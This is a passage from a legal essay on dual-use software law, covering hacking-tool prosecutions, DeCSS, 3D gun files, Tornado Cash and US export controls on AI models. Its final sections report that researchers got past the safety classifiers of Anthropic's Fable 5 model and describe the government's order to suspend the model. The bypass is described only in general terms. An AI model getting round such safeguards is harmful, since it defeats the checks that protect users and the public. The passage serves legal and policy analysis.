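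Diaz compared Bondars to a man who had sold blank plastic cards to middlemen, who turned them into counterfeit credit cards. The blank cards were legal, but an appeals court had inferred in 1985 that the seller intended the fraud, because nobody would have bought the cards without it. Bondars preferred a case about the owner of a garden-supply shop, whom prosecutors had accused of helping customers grow marijuana. The judges in that case threw out the indictment because it did not allege that the owner knew of a particular crime and intended to further it. Diaz agreed that both knowledge and intent were necessary, but found that the trial judge had told Bondars's jury so.

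The inference from the plastic cards works only when a product would have few buyers without the crime. It weakens as the number of lawful customers grows, so it is weak for a garden shop, which has plenty of customers who grow tomatoes. Scan4You's promise of secrecy was most useful to people who wanted to keep information from antivirus companies, so the comparison with the cards seems right, though the other evidence would probably have been enough without it. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, even in the same circuit.

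### Marcus Hutchins and the wiretap law

In May 2017 the British researcher Marcus Hutchins found a way to switch off WannaCry, a North Korean program spreading rapidly around the world. That August the FBI arrested him at Las Vegas airport. Prosecutors said that some years earlier he had written Kronos, a program for stealing banking details, and another malware program, UPAS Kit, and had supplied both to an associate who sold them.

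Several of the ten charges relied on the wiretap law, which Congress wrote with physical listening devices in mind. Hutchins argued that software was not a "device" under that law. In February 2019, in *United States v. Hutchins*, Judge J.P. Stadtmueller held that it could be, as had most courts that had considered the question. Marcy Wheeler, a journalist who followed the case closely, considered this perhaps his most troubling ruling (*MalwareTech's Judge Seems More Sympathetic to Hutchins about the Intent of Prosecution*, emptywheel).

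Stadtmueller also explained that section 2512 contains two separate advertising offences. A seller can commit the first by advertising a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it primarily useful for secret interception, even if the advertisement never mentions spying. The second covers advertising any device for secret interception, whatever its design. A shop that advertised a baby monitor for secretly listening to the neighbours could commit the second offence but not the first.

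Hutchins also objected that the indictment did not say he had intended any particular result. Stadtmueller left that question for the trial, which never took place because Hutchins pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to the first of the two advertising offences. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin's *Plea Agreement* (2019), the government would have had to prove on the advertising count that he knew, or had reason to know, what Kronos was designed for, but not that he wanted anyone to use it in a crime. Of the five cases, this one came closest to punishing a toolmaker for the tool's design.

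Guilty pleas like these settle few legal questions. In the same agreement, Hutchins gave up the right to argue on appeal that the statutes were unconstitutional or did not cover what he had done, so no higher court could review the ruling on software as a device in his case. The other three guilty pleas also left questions open, including whether Huddleston's sales would have been criminal without the Skype conversations. Hutchins had good reason to accept the deal. In July, Stadtmueller sentenced him to time served and a year of supervision, saying that stopping WannaCry mattered far more than the malware (Krebs on Security, 2019).

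Krebs on Security (2019) stated that creating malware is protected speech in the United States, but that selling it is treated differently. That is a reasonable guess from the encryption cases, at least for source code, but none of these rulings was based on it. The prosecutors also had little need to challenge the writing of code, because they had so much evidence of what the defendants did with it afterwards.

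### What Metasploit's makers did differently

The researcher HD Moore released Metasploit in 2003. It is a large collection of working exploits, with programs for controlling a computer after an exploit succeeds. It can do much of what Blackshades and NanoCore did, and criminals use it. The security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009 and sells a commercial version. Prosecutors have charged neither Moore nor Rapid7.

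The most obvious difference is where the customers came from. Blackshades, NanoCore and LuminosityLink were sold on Hackforums, and Scan4You was also advertised on hacking forums. Moore published Metasploit openly for security professionals, and companies pay Rapid7 for it so they can test their own networks. The place of sale is weak evidence on its own, since a naive programmer might choose a bad forum, but it is stronger alongside advertising like Grubbs's, which focused on deceiving the computer's owner.

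The strongest evidence against Huddleston and Grubbs was that they helped particular customers. Metasploit's manuals also teach people how to break into computers, but their writers don't know who is reading them or whose computer the reader wants to break into. Grubbs helped people who had told him they were breaking into victims' computers, so it hardly mattered whether his program also had honest users.

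Features are harder to interpret. Blackshades searched hard drives for 16-digit numbers, probably those of credit cards, and LuminosityLink earned virtual currency at the victim's expense. A technician repairing an office computer has no use for either feature. Antivirus evasion has a legitimate use, although it looks just as suspicious. Penetration testers need it because a bank learns little about its other defences if the first scanner stops the test. Juries would do well to give it less weight than the other two features.

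Some makers of testing tools also act against misuse. In 2023 Microsoft and Fortra, which owns the commercial tool Cobalt Strike, obtained a US court order to disrupt servers running pirated copies of the tool, which were popular with ransomware gangs.

Rapid7 surely knows that some people use Metasploit for crime, but a Supreme Court ruling of June 2025 makes it less likely that this knowledge alone would be enough to convict it. Mexico had sued American gun makers for aiding and abetting illegal sales by dealers who supplied traffickers. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that some such sales no doubt took place and that the makers knew it, but that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers took part in the sales and wanted to bring them about. The case was civil, but Kagan relied on the criminal law of aiding and abetting,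 which Diaz had also applied to Bondars. The ruling would help a company that sells a testing tool to anyone, though it would have done little for Grubbs.

### How Germany and Britain protect dual-use tools

When Germany introduced section 202c in 2007, many security specialists feared that it had made their ordinary tools illegal. The head of a company that tested its clients' security, a computer-science lecturer and a private computer user challenged the section in the Federal Constitutional Court. On 18 May 2009 the court declined to take up their complaints because it found that the section did not put them at real risk of prosecution.

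The judges held that a program has a criminal purpose only if somebody wrote or altered it intending people to use it for these offences, and if there are outward signs of that intention. The signs may be in the program itself or in marketing clearly aimed at illegal use. Being suitable for crime is not enough, so dual-use tools fall outside the section. The security company also obtained malware for its tests that could well have had a criminal purpose, but it was not preparing an offence, because its clients had agreed to the tests.

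This decision is probably the clearest judicial acceptance, though a partial one, of the dual-use claim for hacking tools. The judges agreed that function could not separate criminal programs from lawful ones, but thought a maker's outward conduct could. American prosecutors used much the same kind of evidence against Bondars and Grubbs. Because the court turned the complaints away, its reading does not formally bind other German judges, though they would need a good reason to depart from it.

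British researchers depend more on the discretion of prosecutors. The Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, has issued guidance on when a tool is "likely" to help in an offence. Under this guidance, prosecutors should consider what the tool does and how much thought the suspect gave to who would use it, for example whether they sent it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. They should also consider whether it was developed solely for computer crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and whether many people already use it lawfully.

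These are sensible questions about Metasploit, which would do well on most of them. A new tool by an unknown author would do less well. When Farmer and Venema released the network scanner SATAN in April 1995, it had no established users and no commercial seller, and they posted it where anyone on the internet could get it. They would have had to rely on its lack of exploits and on their tutorials for repairing each hole. The programmer in Leeds is in a similar position. A prosecutor who followed the guidance would probably not charge her, but she would be relying on the prosecutor's judgement rather than on the words of the Act.

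The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, follows the Budapest Convention closely. Article 11 covers programs designed or adapted primarily for computer offences, applies only when a person intends them to be used for such an offence, and exempts authorised testing. The treaty sets a minimum, so member states may still create a broader offence, as Britain did five years after signing the Budapest Convention.

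## How have courts treated other published code that acts when it is run?

Huddleston, Grubbs and Bondars lost largely because of how they had dealt with their customers. Eight film studios sued Eric Corley over a program for which he had no customers. Corley edited *2600*, an American magazine for hackers, and in November 1999 he posted DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs, on its website to accompany an article. He argued in court that he had published text for people to read. A company that publishes files for 3D-printed guns and a developer of software that hides where cryptocurrency came from later made much the same argument.

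### DeCSS

Studios encrypt the films on DVDs, and makers of licensed players get keys that decrypt them. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he knew online worked out how one player decrypted films and wrote DeCSS, a program that did the same on a computer. It produced an ordinary video file that anyone could copy. Some programmers wanted such code so they could watch their own DVDs on the Linux operating system.

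The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to supply technology that is designed mainly to get round a lock on copyrighted works, has little other commercial use, or is marketed by the supplier for that purpose. Suppliers break the law even if no user infringes a copyright. EFF, whose lawyers represented *2600*, stressed in its appeal brief that nobody had accused the magazine of infringement. The studios had formally conceded that they had no evidence that its posting had led anyone else to infringe. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, agreed that DeCSS had substantial lawful uses. The facts therefore strongly supported the user-responsibility and dual-use claims, but neither claim helped Corley, because Congress had banned the supply of the tool itself.

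Corley also argued that an order against him would be futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but he reasoned that accepting the argument would give anyone facing such an order a good reason to get other people to break the law too. He ordered Corley to stop posting DeCSS and to stop knowingly linking to sites that had it.

In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, upheld the order in an opinion by Judge Jon Newman. He accepted a broader speech claim than the encryption judges had. He held that code is speech if a programmer can learn from it, and that this includes object code because a few people can read it. He also held that commands only a computer receives are not speech, while a program's messages to its user may or may not be. In an earlier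 case, the Second Circuit had refused to protect a program that told currency traders when to buy and sell, because its sellers meant customers to obey it without thinking.

Newman separated what a reader could learn from DeCSS from what the program did, which he compared to a skeleton key. Congress had restricted DeCSS only because it could make a computer decrypt a DVD, and that capability, he wrote, "is not speech within the meaning of the First Amendment". He therefore treated the restriction as unrelated to the ideas in the code and applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that the need for a person to start the program made no difference, because a click involves hardly any thought. The restriction passed the test because Corley had not suggested a narrower way to stop the instant, worldwide distribution of a working decryption program.

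Newman's version of intermediate scrutiny was much easier for the government to meet than Martin's in *Junger*, which required evidence that a rule would relieve real harm. The studios could not trace any infringement to Corley's website, and an order against one magazine left every other copy of the code online.

The futility claim succeeded in a related California case, where an association that licensed the DVD encryption sued Andrew Bunner under trade-secret law, not copyright law, for posting the same program. In 2004 a state appeals court lifted the order against him because it found that so many people had copied DeCSS that there was probably no secret left to protect. Trade-secret law protects only what is still secret, so the widespread copying gave Bunner a legal defence, while in Corley's case it only gave Kaplan a reason to doubt that the order would work.

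Programs that decrypt DVDs remained easy to find, but judges used the 1998 Act to stop 321 Studios in 2004 and RealNetworks in 2009 from selling DVD-copying software to the general public. As with encryption, the law had more effect on companies than on determined individuals.

### A book about locks and a device that opens them

Matthew Green, a computer security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and the inventor Andrew "bunnie" Huang challenged the same section of the Act in 2016. Green wanted to sell a book on how to get around access controls. Huang wanted to sell NeTVCR, a device that defeats the copy protection on high-definition video streams so that users can save and edit them. He suggested using it, for example, to show a live presidential debate and a commentator's blog on the same screen.

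The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in 2022 to protect either Green or Huang while the case went on. Green did not need protection because selling his book would not break the law. The Act did cover Huang's device, but the judges held that Congress had aimed at the act of circumvention and "the provision of circumvention-enabling tools", not at what code expresses. They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which the Act easily satisfied because the device would have defeated the protection on almost every video stream. The court thus distinguished explaining how to circumvent protection, which was legal, from selling a tool that does it. The State Department had drawn a similar line between Karn's book and his disk, though both contained the same source code.

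Green and Huang then dropped their individual claims and asked the court to strike the section down for everyone, but Judge Cornelia Pillard refused in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024). Newman had first asked whether DeCSS was speech, whereas Pillard started with the act of supplying a tool, which she called conduct. She agreed with the government that selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops is not expressive just because the burglar wants to read the books.

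The user-responsibility claim is especially weak under this Act, because a supplier can be liable even when the user has done nothing wrong. Every three years the Librarian of Congress exempts some kinds of circumvention, such as unlocking a film to use a short clip for criticism, but the exemptions do not cover people who supply the tools. A programmer can therefore break the law by giving a film-maker a program to unlock a disc that she is legally allowed to unlock.

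### Gun files and the published exclusion

In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable, single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told it to take them down because the files might be munitions that needed an export licence. The company complied, and sued in 2015.

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas and two other states, refused in 2016 to let the company post the files while the case continued. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. They reasoned that if the company posted the files and later lost, the files would stay online for good, so a temporary order in its favour would in effect be permanent. Publishers of code usually cite free copying as a reason not to regulate, but the majority treated it as a reason to restrain publication until the case was decided. Judge Edith Jones dissented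 and would have treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint.

The federal government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. The dispute continued, as the law-journal article *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) notes. A group of states persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to block the settlement. In January 2020 the government moved most ordinary firearms, with their software and technology, from the munitions list to the EAR. It said in the Federal Register that this did not deregulate them and that exporters would still need permission for every country.

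Under the published exclusion, Defense Distributed could then have freed its files from control simply by posting them. BIS therefore added the gun-file exception, paragraph (c), which the eCFR reproduces. Under that paragraph, a file stays under control if it meets three conditions:

- it is for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism)
- someone has made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format
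- it is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-driven machine tool or similar equipment.

So although posting a file online normally ends the control, here it is one of the conditions for keeping it. Anyone who posts such a file on an open website needs a licence, because foreigners can download it. The exception does not cover a printed book of code, a file for a gunsight, or a drawing that an engineer must turn into machine instructions.

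The regulation gives two examples of formats, AMF and G-code. G-code lists the movements a printer should make. For example, the line `G1 X50 Y20 E3` makes it move its nozzle to a point 50 millimetres across and 20 millimetres back while feeding in three millimetres of plastic. AMF describes the shape of an object, and a program called a slicer normally has to divide that shape into layers and write the movements before a printer can make it. This extra step resembles compiling source code, and the judges in *Bernstein* had disagreed about how much compiling mattered. Makers who are unsure about a particular file can ask BIS for a free ruling on it, according to 3D Printing Industry, a trade publication.

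An injunction kept the gun files on the munitions list until 26 May 2021, when a Ninth Circuit ruling took effect and control of the files passed to the Commerce Department (Federal Register, 2021). The Ninth Circuit ruled that Congress had barred judges from reviewing such decisions, much as Richey had found in *Karn*, so it did not decide whether paragraph (c) violated the First Amendment. After the change, 3D Printing Industry found that gun designs seemed as common as ever on file-sharing sites.

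### New Jersey and "purely functional" code

New Jersey acted on its own in 2018. That July its attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing gun files for the state's residents, and in November its legislature made it a crime to distribute them there to anyone except licensed or registered gun manufacturers. The law covers digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or a component. The company now screens visitors to its website to exclude people abroad and most people in New Jersey, and it sends files over encrypted connections.

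Defense Distributed's challenge reached the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, after years of argument over whether judges in Texas or New Jersey should hear it. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Cheryl Krause ruled against the company for a unanimous panel on 12 February. She accepted that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code" that has no expressive purpose, use or intent. Publishers must show that the First Amendment covers their code. Judges should consider whether it is source or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates.

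Krause rejected Martin's comparison of source code to a musical score because playing music is always expressive, whereas running a program may just perform a task. She preferred to compare code to aeronautical charts. Another appeals court had remarked that a chart, though full of information, is more like a compass than a book. She also repeated Kerr's comparison with bank robbery.

Some of Krause's reasons don't fully support her conclusion. She wrote that a "blanket protection" for code would be unworkable, since it must be possible to have laws against viruses and ransomware, for example. But neither Martin nor Newman had offered blanket protection, and a ban on ransomware would almost certainly survive the test that Newman applied to DeCSS. Krause changed the stage at which function matters. In *Corley* the government had to justify its restriction, and succeeded because of what the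 code did. If a judge in the Third Circuit finds that code is purely functional, the government does not have to justify restricting it under the First Amendment.

Krause upheld the dismissal because Defense Distributed's complaint did not explain what its files were or what they expressed. The files it listed ranged from printable models to plain text about federal gun law, and the New Jersey statute does not cover such text. She did not decide whether the files are purely functional. The Second Amendment Foundation (2026), a gun-rights group that sued alongside the company, said the ruling rested largely on "legal technicalities". That is partly fair, but both plaintiffs had declined the trial judge's invitation to add the missing facts.

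They might have had a reasonable case. The file seems to pass Krause's test, as Snuffle would, when a designer shares a model with other designers who study and improve it, but probably not when a customer downloads the same file and presses "print". Publishers who post one file for both groups cannot easily know in advance whether the First Amendment covers it.

The company also argued that the words "may be used" were too vague, because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause replied that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact for a jury, whatever else the file might do. New Jersey's legislators, like BIS, had defined gun files by their function, and the court found that definition clear enough for a criminal statute. The ruling further weakens the dual-use claim for this kind of code.

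In August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Their petition, Defense Distributed (2026), asks whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" or only if it shows further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and the justices have not yet decided whether to hear the case.

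### Software that nobody owns

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum, a ledger of cryptocurrency payments that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. A person who learns which account is yours can see every payment you have made from it. Tornado Cash hides the link between the account that deposits money and the account that later receives it. Suppose five people each pay 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, into the same pool and receive a secret password. Later, one of them uses the password to withdraw 100 ether to a new account. The ledger shows that the money came from the pool but not which of the five paid it in. With a thousand depositors, an observer has far less chance of guessing correctly. Everyone in a pool has to use the same amount, because an observer could match an unusual deposit to a withdrawal of the same size.

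In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers gave up their power to change the pools, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Since then nobody has been able to alter or remove the pool programs, or stop anyone from using them. One man used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, and North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. In August 2022 the Treasury Department put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use the pools. Officials said people could still interact with the open-source code. They thus separated reading the program from running it, much as Newman had done with DeCSS.

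Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett ruled for them on a question of statutory wording. The sanctions law lets the President block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that ownership includes at least some power to control a thing and exclude others from it. Nobody has that power over the pools. He added that the pools had kept running despite the sanctions, so the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

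The speech claim played no part in this victory, because the users had lost on it in the trial court and left it out of their appeal. They won with an argument close to the user-responsibility claim, that the Treasury could sanction the people who abused the software but not the software itself. Corley had also blamed hypothetical users, but lost. The statutes explain most of the difference. Congress had banned tools like DeCSS directly, and New Jersey did the same with gun files, so it was no defence that the publisher had no part in later misuse. The sanctions law applied only to property, which has to be something a person can own.

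Willett's reasoning gives developers an incentive to make dangerous software impossible to control, since a program that somebody can still switch off is easier to sanction. He acknowledged this gap in the law and suggested that Congress might want to update it. The gap is narrow, though. The law firm BCLP pointed out that many groups running similar networks keep some control over them, and the ruling would probably not help those groups.

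### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Although the developers had given up control of the pools, federal prosecutors in New York charged one of them, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The prosecutors argued that he and his partners had built a business around the pools, including the website most people used to access them, and had kept it going knowing that some users were criminals. Storm replied that he had written software and could not stop strangers from using it.

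Before the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges against Storm. She accepted that writing code can be speech but, like Newman, held that what code does when someone runs it is not. In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of the money-transmitting conspiracy but could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges. Prosecutors had dropped the part of the money-transmitting charge about failing to register, so it depended on Storm's knowledge that the business was moving criminal money.

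They dropped it after a change of policy. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop pursuing cryptocurrency mixers for what their users did. Two weeks after the verdict, another senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He added that the department would not approve new charges like the one Storm was convicted of where software is truly decentralised and nobody else controls the users' money. The department thus partly accepted the user-responsibility claim, but it can still prosecute people for what they intended, as in the hacking-tool cases.

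The statement did not end Storm's case. Prosecutors asked to retry him on the two undecided counts, although DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reported that their superiors had scrutinised the case. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reported that, at an April 2026 hearing on Storm's request for an acquittal, one prosecutor seemed to imply that people whose money had merely mixed with criminals' money might be liable too. The DeFi Education Fund, an industry group, warned that letting the conviction stand would give the government "unlimited power" to prosecute developers whose code others misuse. Crypto Valley Journal, which quoted the warning, also reported that members of both parties had introduced a bill in February to protect developers.

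The group overstated the danger, since prosecutors had to prove what Storm knew, and much of their case concerned the website and the business. Its concern is still reasonable, because almost any developer of a popular privacy tool will eventually learn that some users are criminals. If knowing that and maintaining a website were enough to convict a developer, many open-source projects would be at risk.

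A mixer with an ordinary operator doesn't raise this difficulty. Roman Sterlingov was convicted for running Bitcoin Fog, which took customers' bitcoin and gave them different coins back. His main defence was that he didn't run it. The D.C. Circuit upheld his conviction in September 2026, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reported. Storm's request for an acquittal was still undecided in August 2026, when Failla moved his retrial to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

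## How have governments controlled model weights so far?

Tornado Cash's developers held a ceremony to give up control of their pools. An AI company gives up control of a model just by publishing its weights. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can still repair the model, refuse a customer or switch the model off. The US government has so far restricted only models with unpublished weights. It has considered controls on published weights more than once since 2023 but has not imposed any.

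### Waiting for evidence

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study powerful models with published weights. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, received 332 comments and reported in July 2024. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to keep monitoring the risks and to restrict access only if they grew.

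NTIA wanted officials to judge marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing the weights adds beyond what people can already do with hosted models and other technology. If a search engine already leads people to a dangerous recipe, a downloadable model that repeats the recipe adds little risk. The encryption rules of the 1990s had no such test. A program that could keep data confidential needed an export licence even if similar programs were already available abroad.

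NTIA also wanted to measure how long open-weight models take to match the leading hosted ones. It admitted that evidence of a danger might appear only after somebody had built or released a dangerous model. If the danger appears first in a hosted model, the lag between hosted and open-weight models gives officials some time to act before anyone publishes an equivalent, but they have no such time if it appears first in published weights.

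### January 2025: a control on unpublished weights

Six months later, in the last week of Biden's term, BIS created the first export control on model weights, as part of a larger rule on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said the new entry, 4E091, covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" and cited national security and foreign policy as the reasons for it.

The entry applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). That many would take 25,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, about four months. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, BIS did not believe any existing model met the entry's terms, but expected some to soon. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country, and BIS planned to refuse applications by default for countries outside an approved list.

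BIS set a numerical threshold, as the encryption rules had. A count of operations, like the length of a key, is much easier to check than a description of what software does, and the intrusion-software definition, which relied on such a description, had covered many innocent programs. But the count measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do, so the rule would have required a licence for a very large model trained only on poetry but not for a smaller one that was excellent at breaking into computers.

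BIS excluded published weights from the control, judging in the rule that the benefits of letting people publish them outweighed the risks for the time being. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) gives a more practical reason, which is that nobody can contain published weights. The exclusion meant that a company could have escaped the control by publishing its model's weights. BIS had closed the same gap for gun files five years earlier, but it was less of a problem here because few companies would give away a very expensive model to avoid applying for a licence.

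Two further exclusions took the futility claim more seriously than any earlier American control had.

- Someone who retrained a published model and kept the result private needed no licence if the extra training came to no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training, whichever was higher. A company could have taken a published model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and added 2 × 10²⁵ of its own.
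- Unpublished weights were also free of control if their model was less powerful than the most powerful published one, again judged by training operations. Had anyone published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every private model below that level would have dropped out of the control.

Under the second exclusion, the threshold would have risen automatically as people published larger models. In the 1990s, exporters had to commission surveys of foreign encryption products and lobby for years to get the limit on key length raised.

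Nobody ever had to comply with 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given exporters until 15 May 2025, 120 days from publication. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule, complaining that it had "stifled American innovation". BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. In January 2025, the law firm Gibson Dunn had advised clients in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials, a forecast that looked poor in May but much better a year later.

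### June 2026: an order to one company

On 9 June 2026, the San Francisco company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. The model was better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting security holes, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that would use it to protect systems. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitored conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking, including many that were probably harmless.

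Reddie reports that researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive told the government. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

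Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The letter named two products, so unlike the intrusion-software rules, it did not have to define what it covered. The legal basis was odd, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to nationals of every country and did not identify any military-intelligence use. Commerce also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

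The two sides disagreed about how serious the failure was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after the company refused.

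Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do that too.

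Anthropic ran its tests to defend itself, but its claims were specific enough for others to check, while the government gave few details in public. If Anthropic was right, the bypass added almost no risk. Officials could still reasonably have worried about the next bypass, since Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a "universal" one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about how much risk a company may take with a product it knows is imperfect.

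### How the order ended

*Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" on 26 June. These partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The licence exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The general public still could not use Fable 5. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

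By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more ordinary programming work. It had also made four commitments:

- to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
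- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic did not describe these as conditions, but officials had told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, so it had a strong reason to be generous. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result an "uneasy truce". The order also affected other companies. At officials' request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government.

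The order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models itself. It could shut them down, repair the safeguards and restart them, much as a spyware vendor can cut off a customer who depends on its updates. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same letter three days later would have had very little effect.

The procedure was weaker than the one the Ninth Circuit panel had condemned in *Bernstein*. Under the encryption rules, applicants at least knew which products needed a licence, whereas Anthropic learned of the requirement after the launch, in a letter that gave no details of the security concern. Rozenshtein called the procedure "standardless" and argued that Congress should write a proper framework if the government wants to switch models on and off. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous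 models, but with protection against arbitrary decisions.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

If an architect in Lyon asks Fable 5 about roof insulation, the model runs on servers in Virginia and sends her a text answer. The weights stay in Virginia, and she sees neither them nor the model's code. The Commerce Department can call this an export of the model only if it treats using the model as receiving it.

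The regulations give little support for that. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. To control access by a foreigner inside the United States, the government must show a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The House of Representatives seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, which would have been unnecessary if the existing rules covered them.

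Commerce has two possible replies. One is that enough access to a model might amount to a transfer of its abilities, because someone can put a huge number of questions to it and train another model on the answers. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese laboratories of this practice, called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can work back from it to source code. It is hard to see why laborious copying should count as a transfer for hosted models when it doesn't for object code.

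The other reply, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some of a model's answers might themselves be exports. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover a detailed answer about building a controlled hacking tool. That could justify restricting particular answers, but it could hardly justify stopping the architect from asking about insulation, unless Anthropic's filters were so poor that nobody could tell which answers would get through. Commerce's letter also named the models rather than any category of answer.

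The government has a better case about Anthropic's foreign engineers, who may work with the weights directly. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay treat the weights as the controlled technology. But weights are in some ways more like object code than source code, which complicates the case. Rozenshtein also points out that a strict control on the engineers could have been self-defeating, since some of them might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

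### Legion's lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, had built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. In its complaint, filed in Washington on 23 June, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

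MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists the three statutes that Legion said the order exceeded. Legion's most promising argument concerned the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the EAR. If remote use is neither an export nor a release, Commerce had no power under that Act to require a licence for it.

Legion also relied on an amendment to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions. The amendment forbids the President to restrict "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable and its answers qualified. Fable arguably does deal in information, since it answers questions in prose. The argument would have mattered only if the government had also needed its sanctions powers, because Commerce had cited the 2018 Act, which contains no such limit.

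The third statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, sets out how agencies must make decisions and lets judges overturn arbitrary ones. But Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from most of that statute, including its provisions on judicial review. The same kind of obstacle had defeated part of Karn's case in 1996. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers, not just used them badly.

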